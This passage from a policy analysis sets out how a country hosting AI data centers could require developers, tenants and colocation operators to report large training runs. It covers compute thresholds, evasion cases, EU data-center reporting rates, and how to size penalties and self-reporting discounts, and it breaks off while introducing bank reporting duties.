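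| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, a report on each new model at release, reports of serious safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10²⁶ | Company registration, safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, plus further criteria | Results of its risk assessment and safety measures | No |

The EU rule comes closest to requiring a report on a training run. According to the Act's preamble, developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold. But the duty to notify depends on where the developer offers the model. A Chinese developer that trained in Johor and offered its model in Europe would have to notify the Commission, while Malaysia would receive no notice. If the same company trained in Finland and offered the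 model only in China, the Act would probably not require a notice. The Act also doesn't require the developer to name the data center.

In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ intended operations, but it does not have to tell the state that training has started. The full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A host country should be wary of copying this revenue test, because a young company can pay for a very large training run with investors' money.

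The United States once had a reporting duty much closer to what a host country would need. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. According to Heim and colleagues, the order also called for compute providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never became final. There is therefore little experience with the threshold, and *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that no model trained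 by August 2024 had passed it.

*Certified Safe* proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer would need a regulator's authorization before training any model above a large threshold. Violations would be easier to recognize, because any large run without a permit would be one. But the regulator would need experts to judge each application, and the run would have to wait while they did. Requiring notice is enough for a host country that only wants to know who is training what.

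### Chips, days and the smallest site

The choice of threshold largely determines how many sites a law has to cover. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would take about 2.9 million days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same run would take about 289 days with 10,000 chips, or about 58 days with 50,000. The newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast.

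| Hardware | Approximate power, with cooling | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 | 1.4 MW | 289 | 2,894 |
| 10,000 H100 | 14 MW | 29 | 289 |
| 50,000 H100 | 70 MW | 6 | 58 |
| 5,000 B200 | 10 MW | 26 | 257 |
| 50,000 B200 | 100 MW | 3 | 26 |

Few developers would want a run to last more than about six months, because competitors with better chips and methods would overtake the model before it was finished. If 180 days is the practical limit, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 7,100 B200 chips, which draw about 14 megawatts. Training at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision roughly doubles a chip's peak speed and would lower the power needed to about 7 megawatts. For 10²⁵ operations, the figures are 1.4 and 0.7 megawatts. With some allowance for better chips, a host could leave out halls below about 5 megawatts if it set the threshold at 10²⁶, or below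 about half a megawatt if it set it at 10²⁵.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) covers 770 data centers that reported their energy use. Of these, 608 had more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, including 217 with between 2 and 10 megawatts and 55 with more than 10. A 5-megawatt minimum would therefore leave between 55 and 272 of them on an inspectorate's list, compared with 608 under a 500-kilowatt minimum.

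The shorter list could miss the runs that concern a host in Southeast Asia. The outside estimate for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. Even 10,000 B200 chips running for 90 days at 16-bit precision perform only 7×10²⁵ operations. On that estimate, both models would most likely fall above the EU's threshold and below the other three, unless their developers trained heavily in 8-bit precision. A host that wants reports on runs like these needs a threshold near 10²⁵.

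A reporting threshold based on a cluster's speed can leave a similar gap. The 2023 American order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. Half that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two months. The developer would have had to report the run, but nobody would have had to report the cluster, so the government would have had nothing to compare with the developer's account.

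### A duty for each party

A host can compare the accounts of the developer, the tenant and the operator only if it gets one from each. The following duty is an illustration, with numbers taken from the lower threshold. Five hundred B200 chips draw about 1 megawatt and would need 257 days to reach 10²⁵.

| | Developer | Tenant | Colocation operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A run expected to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total, if any part takes place in the host country | A customer, or the tenant itself, using 500 or more AI chips at once | A tenant renting 1 megawatt or more |
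| Deadline | 14 days before the run starts | 14 days after the chips become available | 14 days after signing the lease |
| Contents | Planned FLOP, sites, chips and dates | Customer's identity, type and number of chips | Tenant's identity, declared use, contracted power |
| Updates | Within 3 days of learning that a run will pass the threshold or grow by a quarter, and at the end | Chip-hours every month | Electricity use every month, and any change of tenant or declared use |

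The tenant reports chips and hours because it may be wrong about what its customer is doing. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which software distinguished between types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm could go to a regulator. Customers may also disguise their work. Billing records are much harder for them to falsify, and chip-hours still give an upper limit on any run they could have completed.

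The law must also specify how much a company has to know before a missing or wrong report becomes a violation. Under strict liability, the company's knowledge is irrelevant. Under a knowledge standard, the government must also show that the company knew the facts that made the report necessary or made it false. Some laws define knowledge broadly. US export regulations, for example, include awareness that a fact is highly probable, which officials may infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Germany's energy efficiency law falls between strict liability and a knowledge standard because it punishes negligence as well as intent.

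Courts may object to strict liability if the defendant could have done nothing to comply. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), an appeal from Singapore, the Privy Council overturned the conviction of a man who had stayed in the country despite an order against him that he knew nothing about. It held that strict liability serves a purpose only where people can promote compliance, such as by supervising others or improving their business methods. A colocation operator can ask its tenants what they do and make an honest answer a condition of the lease. But it can't read a tenant's code, so strict liability for the accuracy of that answer would be harder to defend.

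### Five hard cases

The illustrative duty gives the following results.

| Case | Who has failed under strict liability | Who has failed under a knowledge standard | Can the host cross-check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared run split between two countries | Developer | Developer, since it planned the split | Partly; the full total requires the other country's records |
| Repeated fine-tuning past the threshold | Developer | Developer, if it knew the running total | Hardly, if each round is short |
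| A run that grows past the threshold without an update | Developer | Developer, once it knew | Yes, from the tenant's monthly chip-hours |
| A tenant that misleads the operator | Tenant; also the operator, for passing on a false statement | Tenant | Sometimes, from electricity use or the developer's report |
| An operator that never asked | Operator | Nobody, unless the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge | Only between tenant and developer |

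**A split run.** Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6×10²⁵ operations, half in Malaysia and half in Thailand, using 1,000 B200 chips in each country for 103 days. Each half is below the threshold, so a law that counted only local operations would not require a report. A host can close this gap by counting the whole run, including operations performed abroad. Malaysia's tenant would then report 1,000 chips, which could have performed up to 2×10²⁵ operations in 103 days at full speed. That would justify asking the customer why it had filed no developer's report, though only Thailand's records could confirm the total.

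Such splits are practical for some companies. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. Heim and colleagues compare the tactic to "structuring", in which bank customers split a payment to avoid an automatic report. A developer could use 400 chips in each of five countries and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 64 days without triggering any tenant's report. This would still be illegal, but the host would have no second report to reveal it. The main deterrents are slow connections between the sites and the cost of five contracts.

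**Repeated fine-tuning.** A developer has a model that took 9×10²⁴ operations to train and updates it every month with another 2×10²³. The sixth update takes the total past 10²⁵. Each update needs only about two and a half days on 1,000 chips, and the sixth is no different from the fifth. Under a knowledge standard, the developer could avoid liability by not adding up the operations, so the law should require it to keep a running total. California's definition already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the good ones. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning resembles inference on the chips, so a developer has another excuse for leaving it out.

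If a company modifies another company's model, a running total includes the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3×10²⁵ operations, a university that briefly fine-tuned it would have a model above the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines to the AI Act, a modifier counts as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original's training computation. A host country could use the same fraction, but it should add up all the modifications one company makes. Otherwise, the company could keep each one under a third.

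Suppose a developer plans a run of 8×10²⁴ operations on 5,000 B200 chips, which takes about 21 days. The results are promising, so the developer extends the run, and it passes the 10²⁵ threshold on day 26. Under the EU's two-week deadline, a developer that decided on day 21 to continue could wait until day 35 to give notice. By then the run would have used 1.36×10²⁵ operations and might have finished. Under the three-day deadline in the illustrative duty, notice would be due by day 24, before the run reaches the threshold.

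Some developers would claim that they always meant to stop at 9.9×10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. That claim is easier to check against the contract than against people's recollections. A lease of 5,000 chips for 75 days provides enough capacity for about 3×10²⁵ operations, so the host country could require notice from any developer that reserves enough capacity to pass the threshold, along with a statement if the developer intends to use less.

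Suppose a tenant tells the operator that the servers in its hall recommend short videos, and the operator reports this to the government, but one of the tenant's customers is training a model there. Strict liability would punish the operator for a statement it could not check. The operator might then refuse to describe tenants' work at all, and the government would lose a useful source of information. It makes more sense to hold the operator strictly liable for what it can measure or look up, such as electricity use and the name on the lease, and to make the tenant sign the declaration of use. A false declaration is then the tenant's offense, even though the operator delivered it.

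A steady load on the operator's meter may cast doubt on the tenant's story, since demand for videos usually falls at night, but it is only weak evidence of training. A developer's report listing the same hall as a training site would be much stronger evidence, but a developer that had arranged the deception with the tenant would not file one.

**Failure to ask tenants.** If an operator is penalized only for failing to report what it knows, it is safest knowing nothing about its tenants. A host country can remove this incentive by making the failure to ask a separate violation. To check compliance, officials need only look for a signed declaration in the operator's files, and an operator that never asked for one cannot blame the tenant for its absence.

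Data center companies have argued about a similar question in Europe. In a position paper on the EU's energy reporting, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked that landlords report only data within their control, and that they report data from tenants' equipment only from 2026. Uptime Institute (2025) found that colocation operators had no easy way to get figures on their tenants' network traffic. But it mentioned an operator that required its tenants to report the storage capacity of their servers, so a lease can solve at least part of the problem. Germany puts some of the responsibility directly on tenants. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2*, a tenant running 50 kilowatts or more of equipment in a data center legally counts as an operator of information technology.

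Cross-checking in all five cases depends on the parties being independent. A developer that installs its own chips in a rented hall files both the developer's and the tenant's reports, which leaves only the landlord's electricity figures for comparison. If one company owns the building and the chips and trains its own model on them, it files all three reports. The host country would then need an inspection or outside figures, such as the power company's meter readings.

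### How well data centers report their energy use

Data centers in the European Union already have a simpler reporting duty. Those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must submit figures on energy, water and waste heat to a European database by May 15 each year, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The first reports were due on September 15, 2024. The trade association EUDCA told operators that the duty applied even if their country had not adopted its own law.

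By June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35%) had submitted first-round reports. The European Commission's study gives very different rates for individual countries.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
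| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| All 27 countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries had no usable reports, although one of them, Estonia, supplied ranges for three sites. Ireland's low rate is notable because large American cloud companies run many of its data centers. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* told operators to report immediately, although Ireland was still writing the directive's article on data centers into national law. The lack of a national law may have contributed to the poor response, but the study does not test this.

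The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because the estimated total is flawed. It includes data centers too small to have to report, which makes compliance look worse than it was. It also omits some sites, because it relies heavily on a voluntary directory, and this makes compliance look better. The study's researchers could not find out how many European data centers exceed 500 kilowatts, which means the Commission set up a reporting duty without knowing who was subject to it.

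Germany's energy efficiency law sets a lower minimum of 300 kilowatts, according to Bitkom's industry guide *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024). In August 2026, the interview *„Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung“* put the number of German data centers that may have to report at about 1,000, more than twice the Commission's estimate for the country. Using that estimate of 1,000, the first-round reporting rate falls from 73% to about a third. By early July 2026, 482 data centers had reported for 2025, just under half of the estimated total. The new public register names only 319 sites and lists another 166 anonymously, according to the October article *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*.

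Many of the reports that did arrive were poor. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the Commission's study, said that some data centers had reported more electricity for their computers than for the whole building. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports his explanation that colocation operators often lack data from their customers' servers, while figures for total electricity and water are easier to get. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported. The gap in operators' data supports asking them for electricity use and their tenants for chip counts. A law should also treat an impossible figure as a failure to report, or companies could comply by sending in nonsense.

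The directive leaves fines to national governments. Germany's law allows fines of up to €100,000, but none for a missing report seems to have become public. In the August interview, Julian Bothe of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said that officials neither check whether operators publish figures for individual data centers nor punish those that don't. Publishing these figures is a separate duty from reporting to the register. Bothe called on the economics ministry to enforce the law and impose fines where necessary. He also said that operators prominently advertise some of the missing sites on their own websites. German officials could therefore have found those sites with a web search.

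Confidentiality is another reason companies withhold data. EU rules treat figures for individual data centers as trade secrets, and Bothe says the relevant passages match Microsoft's proposals word for word. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), disputes over confidentiality also compromised the second round of reports. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* reports that even in the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, only 44 of 186 large data centers had public electricity figures in late 2025. Developers would guard the size and timing of a training run at least as closely. A host country would probably get more reports if it kept them confidential and published only totals, but outsiders could then no longer point out which companies had failed to report.

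Germany's government has responded to the industry's complaints by proposing to relax the law. *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) describes the draft as a marked loosening for data centers. The draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to publish. The Bundestag was expected to vote on it in November 2026.

An AI reporting law would cover fewer sites than Europe's energy rules, and a host country could use building permits and applications for large electricity connections to list them before the first deadline. Britain plans to create a similar list for another purpose. Its cybersecurity bill would require operators above set capacity thresholds to notify the communications regulator, Ofcom, according to Mondaq's *Too Big To Ignore*. With a complete list, officials would know the day after a deadline which operators had not reported, but they would not know about an undeclared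 training run in a hall whose operator had filed on time.

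## How high the penalty must be

Abungu and colleagues ask for high penalties without naming an amount. The right amount depends on what a company gains by not reporting and how likely it is to be penalized. The usual way to combine the two comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). The essay assumes that people break a law when they expect to end up better off than by obeying it.

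### The deterrence condition

Becker writes the value of an offense to the offender as:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offense, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A company that is indifferent to risk looks only at the average result, so the expression reduces to Y − pf. Let G be the amount by which silence beats reporting, and F the penalty. The company does better to report if:

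p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p

If not reporting a run is worth $50 million, the penalty must exceed $1 billion when the host catches 5% of unreported runs, $250 million when it catches 20%, and $100 million when it catches half.

Becker's p is the share of offenses that end in a conviction, which can be lower than the share inspectors find. If inspectors find 20% of unreported runs but officials collect the fine in only half of those cases, p is 10% and the penalty has to exceed $500 million. The percentages below assume that every company the host catches also pays. F includes everything a company loses by getting caught, so a host that also confiscated the $50 million gain could set the fine itself at $200 million with 20% detection.

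For a company indifferent to risk, only the product of p and F matters, so a government could halve its inspections, double the fine and deter as many violations for less money. Taken to its limit, Becker's argument implies that a government should combine a very small chance of detection with a very large penalty. He notes that English-speaking countries tended to punish severely but catch few offenders in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and he suggests that pressure to save on police was a reason. This approach will appeal to a host country with few inspectors, but it works only if the company can pay the fine and a court is willing to impose it.

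### What silence is worth

The $50 million is an illustration, and the true gain could easily be a tenth of that or ten times as much. The gain would likely come from avoided delay, secrecy and escape from a prohibition.

Delay should cost an organized developer almost nothing, because it books its chips well in advance and can file a notice 14 days before the start without changing its plans. If it had to leave 5,000 chips idle for those 14 days, it would lose 1.68 million chip-hours, or about $6.7 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Releasing a model two weeks late can cost more. If the model would earn $3.5 million a day, the developer would lose $49 million in revenue, though less in profit.

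Secrecy has no market price, but a host can reduce this part of the gain by keeping reports confidential.

A company has the most to lose from reporting if it is hiding from a prohibition. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Johor may need an American license, and its report to the Malaysian government could end up in Washington. Losing overseas chips could reportedly delay each major Moonshot release by half a year, and a lead of that length could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a successful company. The 2023 proposal's reporting requirement therefore conflicts with its request that host countries cooperate closely with American enforcement bodies. A developer in this position gains more by not filing a report when the host passes reports on more reliably.

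| Gain from silence | Penalty needed at 5% detection | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $1 billion | $250 million | $100 million |
| $500 million | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |

An error in estimating the gain produces a proportional error in the penalty. If officials know the gain only to within a factor of ten, they can't know the necessary penalty more precisely than that, even with a reliable estimate of the detection probability. That probability depends on how many sites inspectors visit and what they can recognize there. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million, and projects that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Given these costs, a gain of $50 million is quite plausible.

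### Maximum fines in current AI laws

Only one of the four AI laws with computation thresholds has a maximum fine that could offset a gain of this size.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue | Detection probability that offsets a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 8.3% |
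| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | None, for a single violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million or $3 million | None, for a single violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | None, for a single violation |

SB 53's $1 million limit is in *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2025). Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even $10 million would have been a fifth of the $50 million gain.

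The comparison is a little unfair to California, because most of the duties its fine enforces are easy to check. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish its safety framework on its website. Anyone can see if the framework is missing, so detection is close to certain and the fine only has to exceed what the company saves by not writing one. A training run in a rented hall abroad, however, can't be seen from outside. If a host country adopted California's maximum fine for such runs, a company that hid one would pay at most $1 million, and only if the country discovered it.

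*SB 1047*, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have tied the fine to the size of the training run. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill based this cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a company could not have lowered its fine by reporting a discounted price from its own supplier. However, the fine applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so failing to file a report would rarely have qualified.

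These penalties, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls steep, look less so when multiplied by the chance of detection. The example run of 5,000 chips for 75 days uses 9 million chip-hours, which cost $36 million at $4 each. A 10% fine would be $3.6 million, so with a 20% chance of detection, a company that didn't report the run would pay $720,000 on average. For a run of any size, a 10% fine at 20% detection deters only companies that would gain less than 2% of the run's computing cost by hiding it. To offset a $50 million gain from hiding the example run, the maximum fine would have to be about seven times the computing cost.

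Tying the fine to computing cost still makes sense if the multiple is higher. Inspectors can work out chip-hours from the tenant's records, while a foreign company's turnover may be hard to establish. The fine also rises automatically as runs become more expensive.

### A large company and a shell company

A cap based on turnover works fairly well for a large company. If turnover is $20 billion, a 3% cap allows a penalty of $600 million, more than twice the $250 million needed in the example at 20% detection. At 5% detection, the penalty needed is $1 billion, $400 million more than the cap allows, so the cap would have to rise to 5%. If the company gained $500 million by staying silent, the cap would have to be 12.5% even at 20% detection.

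Now suppose the same developer sets up a new company in the host country, with $100,000 in revenue, and has it rent the hall. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $3,000. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is higher, but a company with no assets cannot pay it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, account for this limit by capping the penalty at the offender's wealth. If the shell company owns $2 million, it can lose no more than that, even if it is certain to be caught.

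SB 53 partly addresses such arrangements by counting the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control, to determine whether a developer is "large". But its fine applies only to large developers, so an independent startup below the $500 million revenue threshold would escape it. A California Assembly analysis describes a lighter transparency report for such companies.

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and make each liable for the whole penalty. This would have applied if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate collection. Proving that purpose could take years, so a host country could instead make any company that controls the tenant liable from the start. This works only if the parent has property in the host country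 or somewhere that enforces the host country's judgments.

### Tenants that cannot pay

If the host country cannot collect the money, it has to rely on things that are already on its territory or that it can demand before the run begins.

The simplest option is a deposit or bank guarantee that the tenant provides before it switches on its chips. If money costs the tenant 8% a year, tying up $50 million for the 75 days of the example run costs it about $820,000. A $250 million deposit would cost about $4.1 million, which is more than a tenth of the run's computing cost. Honest tenants bear this expense too, so a host might ask for less from companies with substantial local assets or a clean record. The deposit has to depend on the hall's capacity rather than the tenant's declared use, because otherwise a company planning an undeclared run would describe its work as video recommendation and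 pay nothing.

Hardware is usually the most valuable thing in the hall. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, 5,000 chips are worth $200 million. By seizing the chips and a $50 million deposit, the host could take $250 million from a tenant that owned nothing else, which equals the break-even penalty when the chance of detection is 20%. But the tenant may have leased the chips or bought them on credit, in which case seizure would mostly hurt a leasing company or a bank. A developer that only rents computing time would lose no chips. The law should therefore specify who has the first claim to seized hardware, and it should spare an owner that took reasonable steps to learn how its chips were being used.

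Making the operator or compute provider liable adds a party that has property in the country and often has less to gain from the violation. Suppose an operator charges $150 per kilowatt per month for 10 megawatts. It earns $3.75 million over the 75 days, so at 20% detection a penalty of about $19 million outweighs the rent. The penalty would have to be much higher if honest reporting would drive away a tenant with a five-year lease, because the operator could then lose up to $90 million of rent, less whatever a new tenant would pay.

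SB 1047's fines for companies that run computing clusters show how low such penalties can be. The bill capped them at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A compute provider renting out 5,000 chips at $4 an hour earns $50,000 in two and a half hours.

Making operators pay every fine that a tenant leaves unpaid would be harsh. A host country could limit this liability to operators that failed to obtain a signed declaration of use or to check that the tenant had posted its deposit. An operator that skipped either step would have a strong reason to ask for its own security from the tenant in the lease.

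Authorities can also cut the power. Thirty days without electricity costs the tenant in the example $14.4 million in computing time, and it stops the run, which no fine does by itself. The cut should affect only the circuits that supply the tenant's cage, because other customers share the building. SB 1047 would have required companies running large clusters to be able to shut down all the computers that a particular customer was using to train or operate models, so it is reasonable to expect these companies to have such a switch. Withdrawing the operator's license is far more drastic and may be a less credible threat, since closing one of the large data centers in Johor would hurt every customer in it. Officials could more realistically suspend the operator's right to accept new tenants.

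Personal liability allows a host country to punish people who might otherwise abandon a company that has no money to pay a fine. SB 1047 required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. A host country could require a director to sign each report and make a knowingly false signature a crime. Kaplow and Shavell treat prison as an addition to the maximum fine, for use only when the offender can't pay more, because prison uses society's resources while a fine only transfers money. But an executive who never visits the host country has little to fear, and a foreign company may appoint a local representative who knows nothing about the run. Someone with authority over the chips should have to sign, and the representative should be liable only for what he or she knew or deliberately avoided learning.

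### Daily penalties

Unlike a single fixed fine, a daily penalty gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to file late, because the amount it owes grows until it files. In the example, notice is due 14 days before a 75-day run, so a developer that never files is in violation for 89 days by the time the run ends. A rate of $2.8 million a day would bring the total to about $250 million.

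Once officials have discovered the run and ordered the company to report it, a much lower rate is enough, because detection is now certain and the penalty only has to exceed what the company gains from each further day of refusal. A $50 million gain spread evenly over the 89 days is about $560,000 a day. EU competition law lets the European Commission charge up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply with an order. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the limit would be about $2.7 million a day.

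Before discovery, though, daily penalties can encourage a developer to keep hiding. Suppose the daily rate is the same whether a developer comes forward or inspectors catch it. Confessing on day 10 costs $28 million, while staying silent to the end carries a 20% chance of paying $250 million, or $50 million on average, so the developer confesses. By day 20, confessing costs $56 million, and silence is cheaper. At 20% detection, a developer has a reason to come forward only during the first 20% of the period.

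### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

To keep confession worthwhile, a company that reports its own violation must face a lower penalty than one that inspectors catch. American law already makes this distinction in other fields. Kaplow and Shavell note that drivers who fail to report an accident generally commit a separate crime, and that a company that hides a release of hazardous substances can face fines or prison on top of any penalty for the release.

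Their model gives the size of the discount. Let s be the penalty for a company that stays silent and is found out, r the penalty for one that reports itself, and p the probability that the authority examines any company that has not done so. A company that has broken the rule reports itself if:

r ≤ p × s

With s at $250 million and p at 20%, r can be at most $50 million. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best r is exactly ps. Nobody comes forward if r is any higher, and a lower r weakens deterrence, because a company breaks the rule whenever its benefit is at least the smaller of r and ps. At r = $10 million, a company that gained $30 million from a violation could commit it, confess and keep $20 million.

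The authority also saves money, since it need not inspect companies that have already confessed. Suppose 20 of 100 tenants have violated the rule and an inspection costs $50,000. Without self-reporting, a 20% inspection rate means 20 inspections, for $1 million. If the 20 violators come forward, the authority inspects 16 of the remaining 80 tenants for $800,000, and each of those tenants still faces a 20% chance of inspection.

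An obvious trick is to confess to something small in order to hide something large. A developer might admit to a late form for a run of modest size when it had really carried out a flagship run. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several violations of different gravity and find that the authority should keep examining companies that confess to the lesser ones. The probability for a company that confesses to violation i is:

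pᵢ = (r̄ − rᵢ) ÷ (s − rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the penalty for confessing to violation i, and r̄ is the penalty for confessing to the worst one. Suppose r̄ is $50 million, the penalty for confessing to a late form is $10 million, and the maximum penalty is still $250 million. The authority should then inspect 20% of companies that report no violation, about 17% of those that confess to a late form, and none of those that confess to the worst violation, a hidden flagship run. A developer guilty of that violation expects to pay $50 million whichever of the three statements it makes, so it gains nothing by lying. In practice a host would still want to check the figures in a full confession, which the model treats as accurate.

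Inspection errors make every penalty less effective. Let q₀ be the chance that inspectors clear a guilty company and q₁ the chance that they wrongly condemn an innocent one. A company then breaks the rule if its benefit is at least:

p × s × (1 − q₀ − q₁)

False accusations weaken deterrence because companies that obey the law can be penalized too. If inspectors miss 10% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent companies, the $250 million penalty at 20% detection deters gains of up to $42.5 million rather than $50 million.

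A developer that confesses loses whatever it would have gained from further secrecy. The model omits this loss because it assumes that offenders keep their entire benefit after confessing, as a factory does when it has already saved money by polluting. If the loss is $20 million, the confession penalty in the example has to fall from $50 million to $30 million. If the developer is hiding from an American prohibition and stands to lose $500 million, even a penalty of zero will not persuade it to confess. A discount can persuade companies that miscounted their operations or missed a deadline to come forward. For companies evading a prohibition, the host has to rely on inspections and on sanctions that stop the run.

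The discount for confessing should end when inspectors arrive. Otherwise, every company could wait to see whether its hall was randomly selected for inspection and confess only then.

### Proportionality

Courts have rejected large fines for failing to report. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the US with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. Carrying the money was legal, but the law required a declaration for anything above $10,000. The government sought to keep all the cash. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, partly because the man's failure to declare the money had deprived the government only of information. In *Chmielewski* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice similarly found a Hungarian fine of 60% of an undeclared sum of cash disproportionate.

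A developer would rely on both cases. The host's best answer is that failing to declare a training run does more harm than leaving a gap in its records, because the report is meant to let officials act before a potentially dangerous model exists. The legislature should write that reasoning into the law, reserve the highest penalties for deliberate concealment and scale them to the size of the run. A company that files a week late by mistake should pay a small fraction of the maximum.

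This answer may not fully persuade a judge. Economists divide the gain by the detection probability, but a court usually asks how serious this defendant's conduct was, which depends little on how many other companies inspectors missed. A penalty of twenty times the gain will be much harder to defend than one of twice the gain. Confiscating $200 million of chips instead of imposing a fine does not avoid the problem, because *Bajakajian* was about confiscation. An order to suspend an unreported run is easier to justify, since it ends as soon as the developer files.

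### Courts that hesitate

Judges and officials may also avoid imposing an extreme penalty by demanding more proof or settling for a token sum. Suppose inspectors find 20% of unreported runs. If courts impose a $300 million fine in every proven case, the expected cost of not reporting is $60 million. If the law raises the fine to $1 billion but courts impose it in only one proven case in five, the expected cost falls to $40 million, less than the $50 million gain.

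A law can reduce this effect by giving courts a range of fines, with a formula based on chip-hours and a list of aggravating factors. A judge who finds the maximum excessive can then still choose a substantial fine. Suspending the run and charging a daily fine also help, because officials can impose both in modest steps.

### Certainty and severity

The oldest objection to high penalties is that offenders respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of punishment. Becker reports that this was a common view among people with judicial experience, and he quotes a British lord who called certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment". He also cites two 1960s studies of seven felonies, based on figures from American states. Higher conviction rates and harsher punishment both went with fewer offenses, and conviction rates usually had the larger effect.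 A 10% increase in either generally went with a drop in offenses of less than 10%. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar conclusion about certainty in a 2013 review of later research, mostly on policing and prison sentences.

In Becker's framework, offenders who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity like risk. Large companies may behave differently, and a cautious board could fear a small chance of a ruinous fine more than its expected cost suggests. A startup that will fail anyway unless its next model succeeds is closer to Becker's risk-lover. If it has less than $250 million to lose, raising the fine from $250 million to $1 billion does not deter it further, but more frequent inspections do.

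The felony studies are weak evidence about data centers, but the arithmetic of penalties is also a reason to inspect more. Raising detection from 5% to 20% reduces the necessary penalty in the example from $1 billion to $250 million. The larger sum is more than the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue, while a host could secure the smaller one with a deposit and the chips in the data hall. A government with a limited budget should therefore first try to raise detection to about 20%, then set the fine once it has a realistic estimate of what its inspectors can find.

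## Large reporting penalties in banking

Governments require banks to report some of their customers' transactions, and in the last decade several banks have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for reporting late or not at all. Banking is the closest parallel to a colocation operator that must report on its tenants. The operator would have less information than a bank, because it sees little more than its tenants' electricity use and leases, while a bank sees every payment.

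### Reports triggered by an amount and by suspicion

American banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), on TD Bank, describes both. A bank must file a currency transaction report within 15 days of a cash transaction above $10,000, or of several smaller ones that together exceed that sum. It must also file a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, if it suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of at least $5,000 involve illegal funds, are meant to evade reporting, or have no apparent lawful purpose.

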